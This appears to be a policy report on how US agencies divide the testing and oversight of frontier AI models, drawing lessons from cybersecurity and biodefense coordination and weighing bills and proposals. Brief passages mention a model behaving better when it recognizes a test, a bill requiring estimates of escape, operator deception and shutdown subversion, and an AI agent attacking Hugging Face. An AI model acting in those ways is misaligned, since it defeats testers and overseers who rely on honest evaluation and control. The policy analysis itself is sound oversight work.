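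Its leadership has been even less stable than its funding. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman then became acting director while continuing to run NIST (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

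Burns's removal may hurt recruitment for years. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work at a handful of companies, any of which could come into conflict with an administration. A researcher who gives up a well-paid job at one of them for government now has to consider that the White House might object to their former employer.

### CISA's losses

Headcounts reported by MeriTalk imply that CISA has lost 28% of its staff, though news reports usually say a third. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 employees have quit or been fired since Trump took office. House Democrats have asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to study the effects, because little is known about how CISA has replaced the knowledge of the employees who left.

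Senator Elissa Slotkin put the past year's cuts to CISA's budget at $385 million, according to *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears* (Gooding, 2026). Trump's 2027 budget would cut up to $707 million more and as many as 766 full-time employees, according to *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026). MeriTalk puts the staffing cut at nearly 900 positions, some of which may be vacant. If 766 current employees left, CISA would have about half the staff it had in January 2025.

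In June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that CISA needed about 600 new people. According to The Record, he also said that hiring could not begin in earnest until the Senate confirmed a director, and that he expected rebuilding to take about 12 months after that. CISA has not had a confirmed director for almost two years.

Trump's first nominee withdrew, and in November he chose Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir. At his hearing, LoSapio denied that there had been an attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021 (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). A Democratic and a Republican senator then planned to place holds on the nomination, which would make a quick vote much harder (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). By Mullin's estimate,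 CISA would not finish rebuilding before the end of 2027 even if the Senate confirmed LoSapio in December.

The losses have already affected CISA's work on AI. Its chief AI officer left in 2025, and by May 2026 the agency had not replaced her. CISA still lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after the company announced it. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, told Axios that CISA would normally explain to policymakers how threats were changing but now lacked "the bench strength". Even before the cuts, some experts doubted that CISA protected critical infrastructure well.

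### BIS and the volume of chips

BIS, by contrast, grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO. But most of its senior leaders took forced early retirement in the first two months of Trump's second term, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mixed messaging or mission pivot?* (2025). Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reports that the White House budget office also withheld $20 million, or 10.5% of the bureau's budget.

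Since then the administration has asked Congress for much more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $303 million and 830 positions. Congress provided $235 million, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). The 2027 request would nearly double that amount and add 290 export enforcement agents and 38 engineers to help judge license applications, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

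BIS needs more people because it has so much to check. In the early 2020s it handled roughly 40,000 license applications a year, or about 70 for every funded position, and many of those employees do not work on licenses. Over two years, Megaspeed and its subsidiary reportedly shipped Nvidia chips to China that were worth about 32 times the bureau's 2026 budget. Kessler has argued that his investigators have more cases and leads than they can handle, according to Torres Trade Law.

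Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Congress that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The 290 agents and 23 support specialists would cost nearly $152 million, or about $485,000 each, so CAISI's annual appropriation would pay for about 20 of them.

The commentary *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) cites a survey by the U.S.-China Business Council, whose members want to sell to China, in which many companies reported long waits for export licenses. More staff might shorten the waits, unless officials are delaying the sales deliberately. The number of people BIS needs is hard to judge because, GAO found, the bureau had no long-term workforce plan and estimated its needs each year.

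### The NSA's advantage

The NSA has largely escaped steep cuts, although the administration purged its leadership in 2025, according to the Brennan Center. Its current director, General Joshua Rudd, decides which models are covered. The Senate confirmed him in March 2026, so he holds a permanent appointment regardless of who runs the security center.

INSA's *Tahira Mammen*, a profile from an association of intelligence professionals, lists Mammen as the security center's acting chief since December 2023. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Rudd began reorganizing the agency in September around five centers, including one for AI with its own chief. Matishak reported that it was unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which includes the security center. The new centers are due to be fully working by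 January 2027, so the NSA may be moving its AI staff around just as it takes on more models to test.

### Pay, clearances and computing power

The top regular federal salary in Washington was $195,200 in 2025. That year Anthropic commonly advertised research jobs at more than $300,000, before stock. The Institute for Progress recommends using special federal pay scales for senior researchers. These can go higher than the regular scale, but they still pay far less than a leading researcher can earn at a developer. CAISI has attracted some excellent people by offering public service and the unusual chance to examine several companies' models. But it cannot count on attracting dozens of them, especially if its directors keep leaving.

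Hiring is also slow. In September, about 250 people with tentative offers from CISA were still waiting for a start date, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) linked the wait to security clearances. The CISA support offices that handle clearances are overworked, so the staff shortage itself slows hiring. Good security engineers may well take other jobs while they wait.

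CAISI most needs computing power to test models that anyone can download. A developer can run its closed model for CAISI's testers, but CAISI needs its own or rented chips to test a Chinese open-weight model independently. Testing agents is especially expensive because it involves many steps and repeated attempts. The Institute for Progress's formula for a fully funded CAISI would allot about $6 million a year to computing, which is more than half of the center's entire current budget.

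Agencies with chips still need skilled people. Testers have to try different software setups to find out what a model can really do. They may then have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty.

CAISI also depends on specialists borrowed from other agencies, some of which are shrinking. CISA, for example, has fewer people to spare than when it helped with the o1 tests in 2024. The same few teams also get asked to write guidance. In October, the NSA's center, CAISI and CISA joined other bodies in publishing advice on preparing for AI incidents, according to NSA (2026). Nearly two fifths of the AI Action Plan's recommendations involve the Commerce Department, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*.

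### What officials have tried

The Office of Personnel Management launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring about 1,000 technologists into the government for two-year terms. It offered roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year, mostly to people early in their careers. The program could help an agency that needs competent programmers, but it does less for CAISI, which needs some people with years of experience with frontier models. Two years is also short when a recruit may spend part of it waiting for a security clearance. It is unclear how many Tech Force members work on testing models.

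CAISI has also sought staff through NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, which invites experts to apply for federal jobs, come as guest researchers or collaborate through nonprofit organizations. Guest researchers can start new projects without a permanent federal salary, but they eventually leave, and some may return to a company whose models they tested. Other agencies could lend staff without charge or pay CAISI to run evaluations for them. The Institute for Progress considers these measures too small to support even the reduced version of the center.

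The pre-release access that NIST has negotiated with developers has been the most productive remedy, because CAISI could not buy an unreleased model from an unwilling company, whatever its budget. The center had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, a large number for so small an office. But negotiated access leaves the testers dependent on the companies whose models they judge. A developer can weaken a test without formally refusing it by providing the model late or limiting how often testers can run it.

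### Whether money helps without authority

Some people doubt that more money would change much. LoSapio told senators, "I don't necessarily believe more money means more security," though he promised to ask for more if his analysis showed a need. Fall had reportedly received a briefing on what Anthropic's models could do before Commerce blocked them, but CAISI still had little influence on the decision. A larger staff might have written a better report without changing that decision.

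BIS is stronger evidence for this view because it has both legal power and a growing budget. In July, Kessler told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that the bureau was fulfilling its mission "more strongly than ever". BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until four months later. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department* (2026), former officials have since described chaos and micromanagement at Commerce under Lutnick and alleged that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. If they are right, 290 more agents would have produced more evidence but would not have made the department act on it.

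Britain's experience, however, suggests that a testing institute can influence developers without legal power over them. Its institute cannot order a developer to do anything, but OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that British testers found. Neither lists any from CAISI. Developers have their own reasons to listen to someone who finds a serious flaw before release, whether or not the law requires it. The comparison may be unfair to CAISI, since some of its findings could be secret. The British institute also has unusually good political connections, as its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser.

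CISA's experience suggests that an agency can lose responsibilities along with its staff. It used to have the central role in warning about software flaws, but Trump gave leadership of the new clearinghouse to the Treasury. A person familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that he still associates CISA with its former director's statement that the 2020 election was secure. Resentment over that statement could help explain both the cuts and the smaller role.

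It seems better to fund CAISI before giving it authority. The funding would be small by federal standards, and better tests would be useful to developers even if no official acted on them. If Congress made testing compulsory while the center could afford only about 28 people, developers would have to wait in line for approval, a delay that opponents of licensing have warned about. BIS needs enforcement staff too, but in the Megaspeed case it mainly lacked a decision from the top.

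## What cybersecurity and biodefense show about divided responsibility

Presidents and Congress have tried most of the usual remedies for divided responsibility in cybersecurity and biodefense. Through both orders and statutes, they gave agencies fixed roles, wrote national strategies and created White House coordinators. GAO has reviewed both fields repeatedly, and its reviews provide a good record of how these remedies worked.

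### Fixed roles for cyberattacks

In 2016 Lisa Monaco, President Obama's homeland security adviser, said that companies and citizens too often had to ask "who do I call for help?" after a cyberattack, according to MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*. Obama tried to answer that question on July 26 with a directive, PPD-41. He divided the response to a cyberattack into jobs that agencies carry out at the same time and named a lead agency for each, according to The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016).

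| Job | Lead | What the lead did after the SolarWinds breach |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate the attack and identify the attacker | FBI | Identified victims, collected evidence and analyzed who was responsible |
| Help victims protect and repair their systems | Homeland Security, now through CISA | Ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected software; released a free detection tool |
| Supply intelligence | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Kept the other agencies informed and coordinated collection to fill gaps |

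Whichever agency first learns of an attack must quickly tell the others. For a major attack, the lead agencies form a coordination group, and any two agencies that regularly take part in cyber policy can request one. But President Obama left each agency's authority and chain of command unchanged, so no agency can give the others orders.

The SolarWinds breach tested this arrangement. Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a program that organizations use to manage their networks. The breach affected about 18,000 customers, and the hackers then broke further into a much smaller number, including fewer than ten federal agencies, according to the *Joint Statement* (2021) by the FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA.

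The breach became public on December 13, 2020. The next day, CISA posted its order to disconnect Orion, and on December 16 the agencies announced a coordination group (Marañon, 2020, *Document*). The agencies did not have to argue first about who would collect evidence and who would help the victims. Homeland Security and the Justice Department were themselves among the victims, which gave both a strong reason to cooperate.

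Fixed roles did not help the government notice the breach. The campaign began in September 2019, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021). FireEye, a private security company, discovered it about fifteen months later while investigating a hack of its own network. General Paul Nakasone, then head of the NSA, told senators in March 2021 that foreign hackers were exploiting a blind spot by working from servers inside the United States, where his agency may not monitor them. The FBI can investigate those servers, but only if it has a reason to.

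It was also unclear who led the overall response. In February 2021 the Democratic chairman and senior Republican of the Senate Intelligence Committee complained that it was disorganized and asked President Biden to name a leader. The White House replied that Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, was already in charge. If two senators who oversaw the intelligence agencies did not know that, many victims probably did not know it either.

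### A National Cyber Director with little power

In September 2020, when the hackers were already inside federal networks, GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020) warned about leadership. It counted 23 federal bodies with cybersecurity roles and could not establish which official was responsible for holding them to the national strategy. The White House had eliminated its cybersecurity coordinator position in May 2018. Its plan for carrying out the strategy listed 191 activities but did not identify the resources needed for 160 of them.

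The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up in 2018, found a similar problem. Its March 2020 *CSC Final Report* described departments competing for resources and authority, with "no single voice" to reconcile their policies and budgets. A specialized agency, CISA, had existed for more than a year but had not solved the problem, and the commission found that other agencies' roles were still uncertain.

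The commission wanted a National Cyber Director in the White House with influence over departments' cyber budgets. Departments would send these budgets to the director before the White House budget office saw them, and would have to address any changes the director recommended. The budget office would then need the director's agreement to make significant changes of its own. The commission also asked Congress to consolidate its scattered oversight of cybersecurity into one committee in each chamber. Congress created the director's position but did not consolidate its committees.

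On January 1, 2021, Congress created a weaker post than the commission had designed. Under the U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director*, the director reviews departments' budgets and advises them on whether their plans fit the national strategy. The director cannot change a department head's authority or direct investigations, military operations or intelligence activities. Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* concludes that the director has no independent authority except to hire staff.

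Congress had some reason to be careful. A White House official who could direct FBI investigations might protect the president's friends, and a military commander with two bosses might get conflicting orders during an attack. But those concerns do not explain why Congress weakened the budget powers, which would have given the director some leverage without command of any operation.

The director's office has made modest progress by GAO's measure. GAO checks whether a national strategy covers six subjects, such as goals, costs and who does what. The 2018 strategy and its plan fully covered three, and the 2023 strategy, the first under a National Cyber Director, covered four. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) found that the 2023 strategy still lacked cost estimates and ways to measure results. The office called both unrealistic, although the Treasury was already tracking the dollar value of ransomware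 incidents, which was about $886 million in 2021. GAO assessed the strategy documents, so its reviews do not show whether American networks became safer.

In September 2025, GAO still had three priority recommendations open with the office. In November 2024, GAO had also called for someone to lead a strategy against the threat quantum computers pose to encryption. Two years later, AI models found weaknesses in widely used encryption.

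Efforts to coordinate regulations have gone no better. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (July 2026) identified 117 regulations from 37 agencies, of which 48 require companies to report cyber incidents. Financial companies may have to follow several of 15 such regulations, written by eight regulators. GAO found the duplication by comparing the rules and did not measure what it costs. GAO also asked the National Cyber Director's office, which is supposed to lead efforts to make the rules consistent, about its plans, but had received no answers by June. A forum where regulators were to discuss the problem had been inactive since late 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

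Frontier AI has the opposite problem, because a developer has no general federal duty to tell even one agency if its models break into another company's systems.

In *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, Frazier (2026) attributes the office's difficulties partly to its design, because a director without power over departments depends on the president's confidence. Sean Cairncross's failed bid for a new testing center in 2026 fits that explanation, although Frazier also points to his lack of technical experience. Congress can build a stronger coordinator if it persists, as it did with the US trade representative. It created the post in 1962 because the State Department was letting diplomatic concerns shape trade talks, and by the end of the 1970s it had given the representative "primary responsibility" for trade policy. Trade was an easier case, though, because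 only one department had to give up a function, whereas a cyber director has to influence 23 bodies that all keep theirs.

### Biodefense without a leader

Biodefense has had more coordinators than cybersecurity, but they have not lasted as well. *A National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2015), from the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a group of former officials and legislators led by Joseph Lieberman and Tom Ridge, concluded that nobody was in charge. It found that as many as a dozen departments and agencies took part and that more than fifty political appointees were responsible for some of the work, often with little idea of what the others were doing. The government was spending about $6 billion a year on biodefense and related hazards, but it was hard to tell whether that was enough because there was no common budget or agreed definition of biodefense.

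The panel's history of earlier attempts is a useful warning. President Carter told the health department to write a national strategy for pandemic influenza in 1977, and the White House finally produced one in 2005. When swine flu arrived in 2009, the homeland security secretary took charge because the Senate had not yet confirmed a health secretary. Her department changed its established plans at the last minute, and the White House eventually took over. In 2007, Congress created the post of White House coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, but George W. Bush never filled it. Obama did, without the Senate confirmation the law required, and his first appointee worked mostly on nuclear weapons. The post was vacant by the time the panel reported.

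The panel therefore recommended putting the vice president in charge, with authority over biodefense budgets. Every administration has a vice president, who has direct access to the president. The panel based its findings on four day-long meetings, interviews and a review of documents. These are good evidence of how the tasks were divided, but weaker evidence that a single leader would have produced better results, because the panel had no such example to study.

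Just Security welcomed the recommendations in 2016 but found they left gaps. It cited the case of Thomas Eric Duncan, who died of Ebola in Dallas in 2014 after a hospital first sent him home. That kind of mistake has more to do with whether a nurse's notes about a patient's travel reach the doctor, and a vice president can't prevent it.

President Trump issued a National Biodefense Strategy in September 2018. It was the first to cover natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks together, which the panel had wanted, but he put the health secretary in charge of the committee that would carry it out. In February 2020, GAO reported that the departments had no clear process for making joint decisions and had not settled who could enforce them. For instance, even if one department agreed that another's program was more urgent, no one could make it give up money for that program.

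With the coronavirus already spreading, Trump put Health Secretary Alex Azar in charge of a task force on January 29, replaced him with Vice President Mike Pence on February 26, and gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency the lead in running the response in mid-March. Leadership thus changed twice in about seven weeks. Even within the health department, GAO later found, three agencies had been unclear about which of them was in charge of handling about 1,100 Americans who were brought home from abroad and quarantined. The confusion put the evacuees, federal staff and nearby towns at risk of infection.

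Pence's appointment was close to what the panel had recommended, but it was a poor test of the idea. The panel wanted a vice president to spend years settling budgets and rehearsing plans before an outbreak, whereas Pence took over during one. It is also easy to blame too much on how the US government was organized, since Britain's far more centralized government also acted late.

President Biden moved leadership of biodefense back to the White House. His October 2022 strategy put the national security adviser in charge of coordinating policy and set targets such as having a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. He had asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics, but Congress did not provide it.

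In December 2022 Congress created a permanent Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House so that each president would not have to start again. The office opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a doctor and retired general. The Trump administration let it empty in 2025, although the law creating it had not changed. Presidents of both parties had treated the 2007 coordinator similarly, and Congress has few ways to make a president listen to an adviser he does not want.

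### Whether duplication helps

The commissions mostly treated overlap as a defect. The political scientist Martin Landau defended it in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He described a flight in which the rudder failed and the pilot landed safely using other controls, and argued that governments need backups for the same reason aircraft do.

He argues that if each of *n* testers misses a dangerous model with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is *p*ⁿ. If each tester misses one dangerous model in ten, two testers would both miss one in a hundred and three would all miss one in a thousand, while the cost of testing would only double or triple.

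Landau took this reasoning from engineering and applied it to features of American government such as the separation of powers. He did not measure how well overlapping agencies performed, but early 2020 is an example of what happens without a backup. American laboratories depended on a single coronavirus test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. When many of the first kits turned out to be faulty in February, most laboratories could do little testing of their own until the Food and Drug Administration relaxed its rules at the end of the month. The SolarWinds breach also supports Landau, since the government's defenses missed the hackers and a private company detected them.

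Scott Sagan, who studies the safety of nuclear weapons, doubts that backups in real organizations are independent. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he used declassified records to reconstruct accidents and false alarms in American nuclear forces. Safety devices had helped cause some of them. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he gave several reasons why adding guards might not make nuclear sites safer.

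A single cause can defeat every safeguard at once. Suppose three testers would together miss only one in a thousand dangerous models. If a shared cause defeats all three on 5% of those models, they will miss about one in twenty. SolarWinds affected agencies with separate security teams because they had all trusted updates from the same supplier.

People also check less carefully when they know someone else is checking. If two testers rely on each other and each misses a third of the dangerous models instead of a tenth, together they will miss one in nine, which is slightly worse than one careful tester working alone. Managers may also take bigger risks because they believe the backup will protect them. Finally, adding guards adds people who could steal what they are guarding.

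Sagan's evidence comes from detailed cases, many of which he studied because something had gone wrong. These cases show that redundancy can backfire, but not how often it does, since a backup that works leaves less of a record. His argument can be reconciled with Landau's, because Landau's arithmetic is right when checks are independent and Sagan explains why they often aren't.

CAISI and the NSA both test frontier models for hacking ability, but their tests may be only partly independent. Although the agencies have different staff and presumably ask different questions, both usually get the model from its developer. An outdated copy would therefore mislead both, as would a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test. Each agency might also skip a difficult check because it assumes the other has done it. If both hold copies of an unreleased model's weights, a thief has two government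 targets instead of one.

Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, who are law professors, start from the assumption that overlap is here to stay. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), they argue that Congress often divides authority deliberately and that merging agencies is costly and may only create new boundaries. They recommend tools for agencies that have to share a field:

- a duty to consult, which is stronger if the deciding agency must answer the other's advice in writing
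- formal agreements on who does what
- joint rules, such as the 2010 standards on cars' fuel economy and greenhouse gas emissions
- direction from the president, through orders, budget review or a White House coordinator

Freeman and Rossi worked from statutes and examples of what agencies had done. They did not show that agencies using these tools achieve better results than others, and good comparisons would be hard to find. Their work is most useful for telling strong coordination from weak. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director must consult several officials before deciding whether a model is covered but need not answer their objections. This requirement is close to the weakest tool on the list, and requiring a written answer would add almost no burden.

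### How far the lessons apply to AI

The most transferable lesson from SolarWinds is to assign roles before an incident. The roles in PPD-41 would already cover much of the response to an attack by AI agents, with the FBI investigating and CISA helping the victims. But PPD-41 assigns no agency to examine the model and work out why it misbehaved. Outside groups did that after the attack on Hugging Face, at OpenAI's invitation. CAISI would be the natural choice, and the president could assign it the role in a document of a page or two.

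One part of the directive would need to change. Obama told officials to protect the victim's private information and generally to let the victim decide whom else to notify. That makes sense when criminals attack a hospital. But when a developer's own agents have caused the harm, the developer is a source of evidence and may be at fault, so officials should not let it decide who finds out.

Essential tasks also seem to belong in agencies that have their own staff and powers. During SolarWinds, CISA could order civilian agencies to disconnect the software even though the White House had no cybersecurity coordinator. The pandemic office, by contrast, stopped working when a president lost interest in it. Agencies can be neglected too, as CISA's recent staff losses show, but an agency of 2,400 people is harder to empty than an office of a few dozen. A White House coordinator such as Jay Clayton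 can still settle disputes between departments if the president backs him and he has some say over their budgets, but he is poorly suited to hold duties that must continue after the next election.

Fewer people can check an unreleased frontier model for danger than can spot a cyberattack or a disease outbreak. Thousands of companies watch for cyberattacks, and FireEye needed nobody's permission to investigate its own break-in. Doctors anywhere can notice a strange disease. But before a frontier model is released, only its developer and the people the developer gives access can examine it. A second or third federal tester therefore adds less than Landau's arithmetic suggests, because all of them depend on the same few companies for access. A right to examine models may matter more than which agency tests them.

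Having so few companies also makes some coordination easier. CISA deals with operators in sixteen sectors, from dams to banks, and many of them are small and short of money. The officials responsible for frontier AI could meet with the heads of the leading American developers together, as the White House has done. The two sides can agree on a reporting form in weeks if both want one, whereas reconciling 117 regulations takes years.

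The older fields also moved more slowly than AI policy can. The White House eliminated its cybersecurity coordinator in 2018, the Senate confirmed the first National Cyber Director three years later, and the new office took almost two more years to produce its first strategy. The biodefense panel waited three years for a strategy. In that time, developers would replace their frontier models several times, and any test written at the start would be useless by the end. The duties change more slowly, since someone will still have to test models for biological risk in 2030, whatever the models can do by then.

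Cybersecurity and biodefense also have decades of incidents behind them, while frontier AI has only a few serious ones. Sagan had a similar problem, since no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident, so he studied near misses instead. The Air Force had kept records of them, and the government eventually declassified enough for him to use. Most records of AI near misses belong to the developers.

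## Proposals for a different division

Members of Congress, outside researchers and the head of one AI company have proposed other ways to divide these tasks. The plans range from a slightly bigger budget for CAISI to a new cabinet department that would issue permits for advanced AI. Four questions help compare them: who can demand information from a developer, who can stop a release, who addresses the risk of losing control of AI, and what would remain under a new president.

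None of the bills was law on December 2, 2026. That day, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that months of appeals from AI companies had produced "no new laws, no real enforcement".

### Writing CAISI into law

Representative Jay Obernolte's pending bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363, would require the commerce secretary to establish CAISI in NIST within 60 days and appoint a director within three months. The director would test models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under voluntary agreements with developers.

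Parts of the bill read like a response to the events of 2026. The director would have a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The director could also publish evaluations, although the commerce secretary would still supervise the director and could presumably discourage publication.

The bill authorizes $20 million a year, twice the center's current appropriation but less than the $26 million that the Institute for Progress estimated for basic evaluations. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The center could pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president earns. Obernolte withdrew an amendment to raise the annual figure to $100 million, and Transformer identified the obstacle as a spending ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin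 at Full Committee Markup*, the Science Committee's Republican chairman said the center should perhaps get even more than the amendments proposed, but he did not want the money to endanger the bill.

The main objection is that officials could ignore even a better-paid center if it has no authority. The bill expressly gives the director no power to regulate or enforce. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank, told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Supporters can answer that developers share more with testers who cannot punish them, and that establishing the center in law would help it recruit.

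One clause takes that trade quite far, as it would bar any federal or state body from using information that a developer gives the center about an activity to regulate that activity. If a company's documents showed CAISI that a model was dangerous, Commerce might be unable to use them to justify export controls. It is unclear whether the clause also covers the results of CAISI's own tests.

The original text does not mention loss of control. Committee members added a duty to assess trends in AI that does AI research, along with work on interpretability and on standards for AI agents. These additions are a start, but assessing trends is different from testing a particular model before its release.

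Obernolte introduced the bill on June 18, and the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 on June 25. The same day, the committee approved a companion bill that would have NIST run a voluntary program for reporting AI flaws and failures. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, lists the committee vote as the last action on H.R. 9363.

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had drafted a much bigger bill, the Great American AI Act. It would give CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The center would leave NIST but stay in Commerce, and it would license outside auditors. Each frontier developer would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year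 preemption of state laws* (2026). Democrats disliked the override, while Republicans worried about how regulation would affect innovation. By July the sponsors had not introduced the draft, and Transformer judged that the provision on state laws had left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to Energy, Defense or State because Commerce's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety. The more cautious H.R. 9363 would let the commerce secretary study a move only to another part of Commerce, and would not require the study.

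### A compulsory program in the Energy Department

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a much more forceful bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up an evaluation program, and every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part. On request, the developer would have to hand over code, training data and the model's weights. Nobody could release such a model without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

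The sponsors argue that risks from the technology are growing "unchecked and underreported" (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). The program is meant to give Congress evidence for later rules. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and the options could include nationalization.

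S. 2938 deals with loss of control more directly than H.R. 9363 does. It would require the Department of Energy to estimate how likely each model is to escape control or deceive its operators. Its definition of loss of control is very broad, covering everyday departures from operators' rules as well as the subversion of a shutdown mechanism.

The bill does not let Energy refuse a release because of a bad test result, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release the model after receiving an alarming report. The ban on release also would not apply to a model that stays inside the company, like the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, although Energy could have asked about that model if it was above the threshold.

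Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) objects that the program's information demands and penalties amount to a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into an active one. The program also has no new funding. Supporters can reply that Energy would need another act of Congress before it could block a release, and that the program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

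However, the critics' concern about delay is reasonable. A developer must supply what the program needs before releasing a model, so officials could hold up a release by repeatedly asking for more, without formally refusing it. Those officials would also work for a department that partners with some AI companies.

LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

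### Outside assessors for the NSA's test

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed keeping the NSA's test under Executive Order 14409 and adding a check on it. The Defense Department would appoint assessors from federally funded research and development centers, which are outside the government but do research mainly for it. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already work with the agencies involved, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers they assess.

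The government already does something similar when it buys cloud services. Outside assessors examine a service's security, and officials then decide whether to accept the risk. The federation would likewise leave the final decision on each model to agencies with security clearances.

After consulting the NSA and CISA, NIST would publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models. The criteria would depend on what an organization does, so a water company, for example, could find out whether it might qualify.

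Another reviewer adds expense and takes up time in a review that lasts at most 30 days. The federation replies that the centers already have contracts, secure buildings and qualified staff. It has a weaker answer to the concern that the assessors would be independent of AI companies but not of the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and would choose them. A laboratory that gets much of its money from the department may hesitate to say that the NSA's director set the threshold badly.

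The president could adopt this plan without Congress, so the next president could drop it. The plan also keeps the test voluntary and limited to hacking, leaving out biology and loss of control.

### A new department

Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders want Congress to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence through their Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538). *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a permit system in which the department's secretary would define "advanced" AI and could tighten or loosen the definition as the technology changes. Developers would have to give the secretary complete access to their computers and buildings. The worst violators could get 20 years in prison, and individual employees could be banned from the industry for 10 years.

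The bill's supporters think that the industry has shown it will not restrain itself and that a government that can only ask questions will always act too late. The four questions have the clearest answers under this bill, because one official could demand information, refuse permission and be blamed for mistakes. That official would presumably also cover loss of control, since the bill is meant to prevent superintelligence.

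However, a new department could not take over all the expertise. The NNSA would keep its nuclear secrets and the NSA would keep its knowledge of foreign hackers, so the secretary would have to borrow specialists much as CAISI does. The department would need years to hire its own staff, and until then developers would either wait for permits or get them from people who could not yet judge the models. The best reply is that an agency can start small and grow, and that a cabinet secretary can borrow specialists more easily than the head of a small center in NIST can.

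The permit requirement would remain in force under a new president, but that president could appoint a secretary who approved every application or refused permits to companies the president disliked. In November it was still unclear whether more moderate Democrats would support the bill, according to Wilkins.

### Keeping the present bodies under a coordinator

The simplest plan is to leave every task where it is and have someone in the White House make the departments work together. Clayton's task force is the current version. In June, Senator Budd's office wrote to two officials and copied five more to ask that the NSA and CAISI, a small testing center, work together. The number of recipients shows why someone might want a coordinator.

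A White House coordinator could start work on the day of appointment and would need no new law. If the NSA and CAISI disagreed about a model, the coordinator could take the dispute to the president. The objection is that earlier White House coordinators had only as much influence as the president of the day gave them. The role also adds no powers, so if no department can stop a release, the coordinator cannot either.

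This plan does combine well with H.R. 9363, because the director of CAISI would have a right to be in the room.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined five principles for a law that would give the government power it now lacks: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. He opposes a general pause.

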